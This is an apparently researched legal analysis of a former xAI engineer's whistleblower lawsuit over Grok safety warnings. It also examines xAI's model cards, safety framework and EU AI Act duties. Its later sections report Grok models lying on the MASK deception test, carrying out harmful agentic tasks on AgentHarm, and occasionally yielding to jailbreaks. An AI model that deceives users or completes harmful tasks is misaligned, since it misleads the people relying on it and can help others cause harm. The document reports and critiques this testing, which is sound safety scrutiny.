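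If Kim's contract names a court outside California, he may be able to cancel that clause. A California law protects employees who mainly live and work in the state from having to take disputes that arose there to another state, unless they had their own lawyer when they negotiated the clause. The law also covers arbitration in another state, but it would not stop xAI from insisting on arbitration in California.

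### Giving another reason for the dismissal

If the case goes ahead, xAI will have to address why Ba dismissed Kim. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* presents the dispute as whether Kim was fired for his safety complaints or for a "legitimate performance-related reason". That is the law firm's description of the legal question. There is no report that xAI has accused Kim of poor work.

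xAI would need good records to argue that it fired Kim for poor performance, since he says it promoted him to a key position within months. A reorganization might be easier to defend as the reason if other people in similar jobs left at the same time. xAI could also say that Kim had become impossible to work with, but that would be riskier, since a jury might conclude that he was difficult mainly because he kept asking for safety tests. Under California's whistleblower law, xAI would also have to meet an unusually high standard of proof to show that it would have fired him anyway.

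xAI would probably need Ba to explain the decision, and he left in February 2026. He may want to defend his own reputation more than the company's money. His interests and Musk's could also conflict. If Ba testifies that Musk knew about the testing and was content with it, he would contradict Kim's claim that he ignored Musk's orders, but he would also bring Musk into a dispute that Kim has so far kept him out of.

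## What California law requires Kim to prove

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, has put online, contains five claims. Two are for retaliation, under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of California's Labor Code. The others are wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith that California law makes part of every contract. Press reports mostly describe the case as one of retaliation and wrongful discharge.

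Most of the case depends on section 1102.5, which forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for reporting what he has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Kim has to prove that he gave information to the right kind of person, that he reasonably believed it showed a violation, and that giving it contributed to his dismissal. He doesn't have to prove that xAI broke any law in training Grok. The dismissal itself should be easy to prove, since he says a personnel officer took his laptop and walked him out that evening.

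### What Kim reported, and to whom

The complaint supplies dates and names that the press accounts left out.

| Date | What Kim says he reported | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for AI safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks, Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could guide people in making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; also Ba, without a separate date |
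| From about June 2025 | Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | The weapons risk again, with a request for stronger tests and training to refuse | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by Grok | xAI's legal department, Ba, the co-founder Guodong Zhang and a member of the safety team |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress of the bias project | Musk |

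Section 1102.5 covers reports to anyone senior to the employee, and to colleagues with the power to investigate or correct a violation. Ba had supervised Kim since December 2024, and Musk ran the company. Kim says he also presented his findings to Lily Lim, the company's head of legal, who could investigate. Hendrycks is less certain to qualify, because he was an outside adviser on a token salary and may not have had the power to correct anything. Kim's claim over the January warning about weapons would therefore be much stronger if he can show that Ba heard it too.

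xAI can't escape by arguing that Ba already knew how little testing Grok got. The California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023) concerned a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner that he hadn't paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. The lower courts found no protected disclosure, and the Court of Appeal reasoned that she had told the owner nothing new. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the law protects a report even if the recipient knows of the violation or is responsible for it. A federal appeals court had read the law the same way in the Ninth Circuit's *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022).

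Kim also says he moved to the AI safety team full-time in July 2025, which made reporting Grok's faults part of his job. That doesn't rule out protection, because the statute expressly covers reports an employee makes as part of his duties.

### Whether a warning of danger discloses a violation

xAI's best argument is that Kim warned about danger rather than illegality, because section 1102.5 refers to violations of statutes, rules and regulations. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a California state university's notice to employees, adds unsafe working conditions, but only where they concern employees' safety or health. Neither covers a warning about a product that might help a stranger kill people, unless making or selling the product breaks a law.

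The California Supreme Court said in the bartender's case that the statute excludes mere disagreements over "discretionary decisions" and "policy choices". How many engineers to assign to safety is normally a discretionary decision, so Kim's December 2024 complaint looks weak. His July 2025 request for stronger tests has the same problem, unless he tied it to something xAI was legally required to do.

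SpaceX has already won a case on much the same point. In *Blasdell v. Space Exploration Technologies* (California Court of Appeal, 2019), a technician who tested electronic rocket parts had complained that the written test instructions were unworkable and that colleagues departed from them. He had also emailed Musk about problems on the production line. The trial judge kept that email and similar evidence from the jury because breaking a company's own procedures isn't illegal. The technician could present only evidence that SpaceX had falsified test records, which is a federal crime when the parts are for spacecraft. The jury ruled against him nine to three, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it in other cases, but the companies can make the same argument about Grok's tests.

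The appeal court in Blasdell's case also held that the law protects employees who get the facts wrong but not those who get the law wrong. That rule would hurt Kim, who isn't a lawyer and whose legal theories are far from obvious. But a published 2025 decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, supports the opposite view. According to the National Law Review, Manuel Contreras believed that his employer was breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than coworkers with similar duties. The act forbids only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and his wasn't based on any of these. A jury still awarded him more than $182,000. The trial judge threw out the whistleblower verdict, and the Court of Appeal restored it.

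The court said an employee can be mistaken about the facts, the law or both (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2025). The jury usually decides whether the mistake was reasonable. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* explains that the employee still can't rely on a law that doesn't exist. Contreras had two advantages that Kim may lack. He had left school after tenth grade, so a jury could forgive his misreading, and a deputy labor commissioner had indicated to him that there might be a violation.

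Kim has a computer science degree and could ask company lawyers about the law. He says he sent them his August report, which helps him because engineers don't usually send purely technical disagreements to the legal department. If Lim told him that the findings raised a legal problem, it was probably reasonable for him to believe so, but if she explained that no law applied, that belief would be hard to defend afterwards. xAI may try to keep her answer out of court as confidential legal advice.

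### The laws Kim says he had in mind

For the weapons warnings, Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B). It forbids giving someone information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it in a federal crime of violence. The lawyers describe a company that "knew or had reason to know" of a user's intentions, but the statute requires actual knowledge, which a company with millions of users will seldom have about any one of them. They also say Kim warned that Grok could give such instructions to someone planning an attack, but they don't allege that it had.

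Kim can cite the bartender's case, in which the California Supreme Court said that a disclosure may call attention to a "violation or potential violation". But the bartender's wages were already overdue, so the court didn't need to decide how far the protection extends to breaches that haven't happened. It would make little sense to protect an engineer who reports an illegal release but not one who tries to stop it beforehand. Kim's weapons warning is further from an actual violation, because xAI would break this law only if a user planned a violent crime, Grok helped and xAI knew of the plan.

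Kim's warning about racial bias is a stronger basis for his claim, because he says he had measured the bias and Grok was already discriminating. But it is hard to identify a law that the bias broke. The complaint relies on section 11549.63 of the Government Code, which says that no group "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. That section is part of a 2024 act mainly about how state agencies use generative AI, and the word "should" suggests a principle rather than a requirement. Civil rights statutes are enforceable, but they generally require that someone lose a job, a loan or a service. A bad score in a laboratory test does not harm an applicant unless an employer acts on a similar score.

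Kim's best legal theory is probably based on consumer protection law. In his complaint, he cites a California statute that prohibits claiming a product has qualities it lacks, and says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased. If xAI advertised Grok that way while its own tests showed systematic bias, it was already violating the statute, even if no user had committed a crime.

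But Kim doesn't allege in the complaint that he mentioned customers or advertising to anyone before he lost his job, so xAI will argue that his lawyers came up with the theory afterward. Blasdell had the same problem. He first named the statute on spacecraft parts when SpaceX asked the judge to end the case, and the California Court of Appeal noted that he had never suggested to his superiors that the practice was unlawful. In another 2019 case, *Ross v. County of Riverside*, a different panel held that an employee doesn't have to say expressly that the conduct is illegal, as long as he reasonably believes it is. Kim will still need some evidence of what he believed in 2025, and even one sentence in the August report about what xAI was telling its customers would help him more than all the statutes his lawyers cite now.

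### Why the EU episode is not a protected disclosure

Kim's lawyers also accuse Ba of trying to avoid testing that EU rules required for a coding model. Section 1102.5 protects reports about state or federal statutes and about "a local, state, or federal rule or regulation", which on an ordinary reading does not include EU law.

The closest decision found is a 2013 federal ruling, summarized in Midpage's *Dauth v. Convenience Retaukers LLC*. An employee had relied on generally accepted accounting principles, the standard rules for American company accounts. The judge dismissed his claim under a neighboring part of section 1102.5 but allowed him to amend it. The judge's reason was that those principles are not a state or federal statute or regulation, and the same reasoning should apply to an EU regulation.

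Kim's lawyers may see the problem, because they list no European law among those his disclosures concerned. They also don't say that he reported the episode, though they can still use it to argue that Ba was hostile to safety rules. If Ba's alleged misstatements also deceived American customers or investors, reporting them might qualify under American law, but the complaint doesn't argue this.

### Proving why Ba fired him

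Section 1102.6 sets out what each side must prove. The leading case interpreting it is the California Supreme Court's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through home improvement stores. He reported his supervisor for ordering him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color, so that the stores would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him after he failed to meet the goals of a performance improvement plan.

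A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he couldn't show that his employer's stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. An employee only has to show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor", even if the employer also had genuine reasons. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. "Clear and convincing" means highly probable, which is much harder to prove than more likely than not.

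The order of events helps Kim meet his half of this test. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight say that Ba received a copy of the August report. On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the bias project, and Musk told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric (a scoring guide for a model's answers) used to evaluate xAI's models. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, said that the safety project was "not working out", and fired him.

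Kim's case has gaps. The complaint doesn't say that Ba knew about Friday's meeting. Ba had also tolerated Kim's complaints for nine months without firing him, and his alleged remark that AI will kill everyone anyway dates from the fall of 2024, before the earliest complaint Kim describes. Ba may simply have resented a subordinate who had Musk's attention. But Kim had it that Friday because of his findings on bias, and a jury could easily decide that the findings contributed to his dismissal.

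If xAI has no record of poor performance from before the dismissal, it will struggle to meet its half of the test. It would depend on Ba's testimony, and Kim says he put Hendrycks on the phone during the meeting and that Hendrycks said there was no basis for firing him. Hendrycks allegedly called later that night to say that Ba had kept changing his reason, and he can testify to that himself. He now runs CAIS with Kim. xAI will use that to question his neutrality, but he was its own safety adviser at the time. Kim could still lose, because the lack of a good reason for firing him doesn't turn a policy disagreement into a protected disclosure. Most California employees work "at will", so an employer can fire them for a bad reason or none, as long as the reason isn't illegal.

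If xAI instead has notes from July showing that the project had missed its deadlines and that Ba planned to remove Kim, Kim could still meet his half of the test. xAI would then have to show that it would very probably have fired him that September even if he had never reported anything. Its lawyers would need to explain why it didn't return him to research tools, a job it had promoted him to in December 2024. They would also need to show that the deadlines were real and that other people lost their jobs for missing them.

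If xAI managed all that, Kim would lose the entire section 1102.5 claim. Employers sometimes succeed. SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* describes a Sacramento County analyst whose suit failed before trial even under the rules from Lawson's case.

A note written after the August report would be much weaker evidence, since a jury might suspect that Ba wrote it to prepare for the firing. "Not working out" is also an awkward reason for xAI to adopt, because it sounds like a comment on performance but refers to the project that produced Kim's report.

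### The 90-day presumption

Some retaliation claims have been easier to prove in California since January 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, the court presumes in the employee's favor unless the employer rebuts the presumption. For Kim's dismissal, that period began on 17 June 2025. It includes the July warning, the August report and the update to Musk, but not the complaints of December and January.

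The presumption appears in section 98.6 and the Equal Pay Act, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) describes it the same way. Some legal summaries, including the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023), also apply it to section 1102.5, but the bill's text doesn't support that.

Kim can probably still use the presumption, because he has also sued under section 98.6. That section forbids retaliation for conduct that other parts of the Labor Code protect, and the California Supreme Court has confirmed that these include section 1102.5. Section 98.6 doesn't specify how much evidence xAI needs to rebut the presumption. Kim gets no presumption for his claim under section 1102.5 itself, but xAI has to meet the clear and convincing standard there. Both claims require a protected disclosure.

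### Wrongful discharge and the other claims

An employer may not fire even an at-will employee for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy. To stop judges from inventing policies, California courts require that the policy be well established, benefit the public and be based on a statute or the constitution. The policy against punishing whistleblowers qualifies, so Kim's discharge claim will largely depend on his retaliation claim. In Killgore's case, the Ninth Circuit revived both claims together for that reason.

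This claim is harder to prove in one respect. The jury in Blasdell's case had to decide whether his reports were a "substantial motivating reason" for his dismissal, a higher standard than a contributing factor. Kim also bases the claim directly on the Government Code section about AI, arguing that he was trying to uphold the state's policy. That argument might help him if a judge finds that he reported no violation, but the section is a recent statement of principles and may not count as a well-established policy.

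The unfair competition claim is that the firing itself was an unlawful business practice. It adds little, because that law allows restitution and court orders but not damages. In the good faith claim, Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting (becoming his to keep). In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the duty of good faith doesn't give at-will employees any general protection from dismissal. The court left room for claims by workers fired to cheat them out of pay they had already earned, but it is doubtful that unvested shares count as earned pay.

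### What Kim could recover

Kim can seek lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress, and legal fees under section 1102.5. Each retaliation section also carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. Section 98.6 also provides for reinstatement, but Kim didn't include it in the complaint's list of requests.

The size of Kim's share grant isn't public, but a hypothetical example shows roughly what he may have lost. Technology companies often let shares vest over four years. Kim worked at xAI for about 17 months, so on that schedule about 65 percent of his shares would be unvested. If his grant had been one ten-thousandth of xAI, it would have been worth $25 million at the $250 billion value the SpaceX deal put on the company, and the unvested part about $16 million.

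The valuation date could change that figure a lot. xAI was private in September 2025, so any price for its shares would have come from a funding round or an appraisal. The merger set another price in February 2026, and SpaceX shares have had a market price since June. xAI will prefer whichever date gives the lowest figure. Kim will argue that he would have kept his shares through the merger and the stock market debut.

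To recover for shares that would have vested later, he also has to persuade the jury that he would have stayed at xAI. His complaint makes that harder because it says most of the safety team left after he did, which suggests he might have left too. The court would subtract what he has earned elsewhere, including at CAIS.

Punitive damages require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. A company generally has to pay them only if a senior decision-maker committed or approved the misconduct. Ba, as a co-founder with power over research staff, probably counts as one. Kim also says he messaged Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no reply. His lawyers could argue that Musk approved the firing by not reversing it, though that would be hard to reconcile with their account that Musk wanted proper testing.

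### How SpaceX could be liable

SpaceX bought xAI after Kim's dismissal, so he needs a legal basis for holding SpaceX responsible. The complaint addresses SpaceX mainly in one sentence, which alleges that the company "owns and operates xAI and has taken on its assets and liabilities".

A buyer that agrees to take on a company's liabilities has to pay them, and so does a corporation that legally merges with another and survives the merger. Whether SpaceX did either depends on the details of its deal with xAI. If SpaceX bought xAI's stock and kept it as a separate subsidiary, any debt to Kim would normally stay with xAI. If SpaceX later absorbed xAI, as Musk said in May 2026 that it would, the debt would normally have moved with the business. Renaming xAI would not by itself transfer the debt. The merger papers and state corporate filings should settle most of this.

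Kim could otherwise ask the court to disregard the separation between the companies. California judges do that when two companies are run as one and treating them as separate would be unjust, for example because the owner has drained the subsidiary of money. The argument is difficult, and sharing a chief executive is not enough to support it.

Having SpaceX as a defendant matters most if xAI can't pay or if the jury awards punitive damages, which depend partly on the defendant's wealth. SpaceX is much richer than xAI.

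### SB 53 and the federal bill

A newer California law fits Kim's weapons warnings much better. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California statutes don't normally apply to earlier events unless the legislature says so, and the complaint doesn't rely on SB 53.

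SB 53 protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act itself. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

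Kim would probably have qualified for protection under SB 53 from July 2025, when he says he joined the safety team and helped collect data on catastrophic risks. It is less clear whether he would have qualified while he ran research tools. His warnings about biological weapons are the kind of report SB 53 covers, although a jury would have to find that the danger was specific and substantial. His findings on racial bias would fall outside that part of the act, but they are the stronger part of his case under section 1102.5.

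xAI may argue that the legislature wouldn't have needed SB 53 if the older law already protected warnings about dangerous AI. Kim can answer that legislatures often pass overlapping protections, as they did with sections 98.6 and 1102.5. Neither argument should count for much, because SB 53 doesn't change the wording of section 1102.5.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report security flaws in AI systems, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it would not be limited to staff who work on risk. It would let employees seek reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these claims out of court.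 The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

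## What xAI's safety documents and the EU rules show

xAI published its first model card and its first finished safety policy on 20 August 2025, less than four weeks before Kim lost his job. Such documents show what policy a company has stated and which test results it has chosen to release. They don't show who asked for a test or who turned it down. They can support or undermine much of what Kim says about Grok, but very little of what he says about Ba.

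### Grok 4's missing model card

Musk announced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and xAI released it without a model card. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI and other developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that xAI wanted others to build on Grok 4 without giving them even a model card.

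xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. The only account of its testing came from Hendrycks, its safety adviser, who wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model. He gave no results. Tests of that kind measure what a model knows or can do, and a model can do well on them and still share its knowledge with anyone who asks. Hendrycks's statement is therefore compatible with Kim's allegation that Ba resisted guardrails for Grok 4. It also fits Kim's account that he asked that month for "stronger" tests of biological risk, which implies that xAI already had some.

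xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which appeared six weeks later, doesn't show what Grok 4 was like in July, because its results are for the versions "now available", with the safeguards they had in August. The main safeguard was the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, Grok 4 spent its first weeks without the protection that xAI's published results mostly depend on. The company's log of changes to the prompt would show the date, though it might not show whose decision the delay was.

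xAI also made a useful admission about its older models. It wrote in the Grok 4 card that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". Kim says he first warned about bombs and biological weapons in January 2025, before even Grok 3 was out. xAI didn't specify which crimes it meant, but this is the best support for his early warning in anything the company has published.

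### The August 2025 framework

xAI had been working on a safety policy for some time. In February 2025 xAI (2025) issued a draft that applied only to future models, and promised an updated version within three months. It took six.

The finished *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) covers two kinds of risk. The first is malicious use, especially for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, with a focus on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage. The second is loss of control, in which the people who run an AI system can no longer direct it.

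The policy is most detailed on biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, to identify the steps at which an attacker would most need help, such as evading controls on restricted supplies or growing a virus in animal cells. xAI says its filters detect and block conversations about those topics. For cyberattacks, it relied on Grok's ordinary refusals because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional. It didn't test for nuclear weapons, reasoning that governments already guard the materials and the secret information.

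xAI set itself two numerical limits for releasing a model. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with SecureBio, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. The first limit is a sensible kind of rule, but the three model cards xAI issued in August and September 2025 don't give a result for it. The second is so lenient that passing it means little.

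Racial discrimination, the subject of Kim's best-documented work, doesn't appear in the framework. None of the framework's limits could have delayed a release over what he found, so he would have had to persuade someone to delay it.

It is hard to tell from the framework whom he would have had to persuade. xAI wrote that it assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, but it didn't name the owners or specify who could stop a release. It also allowed itself to release a model whose expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals. The text is consistent with Ba, Musk or a committee having made the final decision.

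In the framework, xAI also promised that employees would be able to report departures from it anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". Ba fired Kim 26 days later. Kim's lawyers don't cite the promise in the complaint, perhaps because his findings on race were not about a breach of the framework, but it could still embarrass xAI in front of a jury.

### Refusals and weapons

To measure refusals, xAI wrote thousands of requests with an obvious criminal purpose, translated them into several languages and had another model judge whether Grok complied. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most about 1 percent even with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around refusals.

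The test is an easy one, because a person who wants to make a nerve agent can leave out the reason or claim to be a student. The figure also combines a dozen kinds of crime, from drug production to hacking, so a weakness on weapons alone might not show in the average. Grok 4 did worse on AgentHarm, a public test in which a model is asked to carry out harmful tasks with software tools instead of just talking about them. It complied in 14 percent of cases.

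xAI's results for knowledge of biology make Kim's concern look reasonable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through xAI's interface for developers and 71 percent in the consumer version. Human experts score about 22 percent. xAI itself called biology the "area of highest concern". All of this came from written questions, and the company didn't report a trial of whether Grok helps novices do real laboratory work.

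Kim says that in July he asked xAI to train Grok to refuse dangerous questions. For Grok 4, xAI credited most of the improvement to the system prompt. In the model cards for its next two models, it described training on examples of correct refusals. xAI can argue from this that it was already doing what Kim wanted while he worked there, so firing him for wanting it would have made little sense. Kim can answer that the safety team won those changes against Ba's resistance. Hendrycks helped create several of the tests in the cards, including AgentHarm and the virology test. Kim says he was collecting data for the team on catastrophic risks that summer, so some of the published results may be partly his work.

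### Deception and political bias

xAI measures deception with a public test called MASK, which has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be convenient, then asks it neutrally what it believes, and counts a lie if the first answer contradicts the second. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. The AI Lab Watch post argues that this has almost nothing to do with whether an AI system would turn on its developers. That seems right. A model that exaggerates for a pretend zoo may only be following its instructions, and a model with dangerous aims could behave perfectly on a test like this.

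xAI tests for political bias with pairs of matched questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compares the tone of the two answers and scores the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias.

Grok 4 averaged 0.36. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated four days after Kim's dismissal, reports that a cheaper model averaged 0.79 when it reasoned before answering and 0.89 when it didn't. Since a pair can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.79 means that at least 58 percent of the pairs scored 1, the worst score. xAI didn't explain the increase or report which side Grok favored.

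| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests answered | AgentHarm tasks done | Lies on MASK | Political bias (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 0% | 14% | 43% | 0.36 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 0% | 17% | 71.9% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 0% | 8% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 0% | 10% | 63% | 0.89 |
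| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | 30% | 27% (modified test) | None given |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 0.9% (harder requests) | None given | 1.9% (different scoring) | None given |

These numbers support Kim's claim that Grok was politically biased when he left, but they don't test his more serious claim, about race. Kim says the legal department had his report on racial discrimination before xAI issued the Grok 4 Fast model card. xAI didn't mention race in that card or in Grok 4's. Since xAI decides what goes into its model cards, the omission isn't evidence that Kim's findings were wrong.

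Kim blames the discrimination on how xAI first trained the model. Outsiders can't easily check that either, because xAI discloses little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that rates AI developers on openness, gives xAI a score of zero for disclosure of how it acquires data.

The cards have other weaknesses as evidence. xAI wrote in one part of the Grok 4 Fast card that it instructs the model to be honest, and in another that the instructions it actually uses don't tell the model to avoid deception. The Grok 4 card originally named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as an outside tester of the model's hacking ability. According to the AI Lab Watch post, xAI removed the name within two days without announcing the change or updating the date on the card, but kept the claim about what the tester found. There may be an innocent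 reason for the removal, but readers of the revised card can't tell who did the testing.

### Which model "Grok Code 1" was

The only model that fits the allegation about Ba and EU testing is the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI announced on 28 August 2025. In the announcement, *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the company said it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename sonic, and had replaced it with several newer versions in response to feedback.

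xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, the day GitHub (2025) began offering the model to paying users of its coding assistant. In it, xAI wrote that it had evaluated the model "prior to release" and had run the refusal and honesty tests on the final version. Developers had therefore been using earlier versions for days before the card came out, some of them possibly before xAI ran those tests.

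The model also failed xAI's own standard. It lied in 71.9 percent of cases on MASK, while the limit in xAI's framework, then six days old, was 50 percent. xAI said the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. The AI Lab Watch post objects that the limit has no exception for coding models. xAI could point to the passage about benefits outweighing risks, though it didn't do so in the card. Releasing the model was probably not very dangerous, since Grok Code Fast 1 had much less virology knowledge than Grok 4. But the release shows that xAI would exceed its own limit within days of setting it, which makes the attitude Kim attributes to Ba easier to believe.

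### What EU law required in August 2025

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

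Only the stricter duties include safety testing. The Act doesn't specify how to carry it out, so the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Reuters (2025) reported on 31 July that xAI would sign the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so xAI's signature didn't bring every model it made under the chapter.

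The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU couldn't yet punish anyone for breaking them. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says enforcement begins one year later for new models and two years later for those already on the market. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so xAI has until August 2027 to make it comply. Grok Code Fast 1 came out about three weeks after the rules began to apply, so any duties covered it immediately, but the EU could enforce them only from August 2026.

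This makes it less likely that Ba's alleged aim was to deceive EU officials, who could not fine xAI at the time. If he misrepresented anything, he may well have done so to lawyers or managers inside the company who wanted to comply from the start.

### Whether the duties covered a coding model

Selling a model for programming doesn't exempt it from the Act. xAI wrote in the card that Grok Code Fast 1 could serve as a general-purpose chat model, so it would be hard to argue that the model was not general-purpose.

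Systemic risk is much less certain. The Act presumes it when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. xAI didn't give the number in the card, but it can be roughly estimated. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) used to process it. In a later disclosure, xAI (2025) said its training sets contained trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach the threshold if it used about 170 billion parameters per token, and one trained on 30 trillion would reach it with about 56 billion.

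xAI advertised Grok Code Fast 1 as compact and charged only 20 cents per million tokens of input, so it may have been too small. But the same disclosure dates the start of its training to about September 2024, the month given for Grok 3 and Grok 4, although xAI had said it built the model "from scratch". If xAI used its larger models to produce training data for the smaller one, the Commission's guidelines would count that computation as well.

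If the model was over the threshold, Ba could have reduced the testing by making untrue statements, for example by understating the computation or exaggerating the model's similarity to Grok 4. The safety chapter allows lighter testing for a model that is similar to one the developer has already assessed and no more dangerous. xAI argued in the card that Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4, and its published scores support that.

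xAI ran the same tests on the model as on Grok 4, except those for political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion. Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks in the EU's safety chapter, and xAI had used persuasion tests to assess it. If the chapter covered the model, the persuasion test is the most obvious one for someone to have tried to avoid.

| Question | Would support the allegation | Would undermine it |
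|---|---|---|
| Did EU law require safety testing? | Training records above 10²⁵ operations, or a designation by the Commission | Records well below that, and no designation |
| Was the model on the EU market? | European customers using it in August 2025 | A block on European users until testing was complete |
| Did Ba misrepresent it? | A message in which he gave a figure or description he knew was wrong | Accurate statements, or an honest mistake |
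| Was the purpose to avoid tests? | A message linking the description to the testing schedule | A plan to run all the required tests anyway |
| Did Musk intervene? | An order to test, delay or correct something | No sign that he was involved |

The first records to check are the training records, which would show how the model compared with the threshold. If it was far below the threshold and the Commission hadn't designated it, the law required no safety testing and the central claim is false, even if Ba behaved badly. He could still have believed the tests were compulsory and lied to avoid them, which would damage his credibility as a witness nearly as much.

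### What xAI changed after Kim left

xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated that the new version complied with that law. It kept both numerical limits. It added periodic audits, but gave the job to the same unnamed risk owners. Where it had once promised that employees would be able to report problems anonymously without retaliation, it now wrote that they could.

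xAI removed that sentence from the next version of the framework, dated 30 June 2026, three weeks after Kim sued. The new version lists "employee escalation" as one way to learn of incidents but doesn't promise protection from retaliation (xAI, 2026). SB 53 protects many of those employees anyway. The change may be unrelated to the lawsuit, because xAI rewrote most of the document to follow the EU's safety chapter a month before enforcement began.

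The 2026 framework is stricter in principle. xAI now says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must complete its evaluations before wider deployment. But xAI still doesn't identify who makes the decision, and it no longer publishes either numerical limit. Outsiders therefore can't check compliance by comparing two numbers, as they could when Grok Code Fast 1 broke the old rule.

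The later model cards describe more of the training Kim says he asked for. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reports that the company trained the model to be honest, whereas for Grok 4 it had relied on instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model on both harmful and harmless requests so it could learn to tell them apart, and penalizing deception during training. Even so, Grok 4.20 carried out 30 percent of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's rate.

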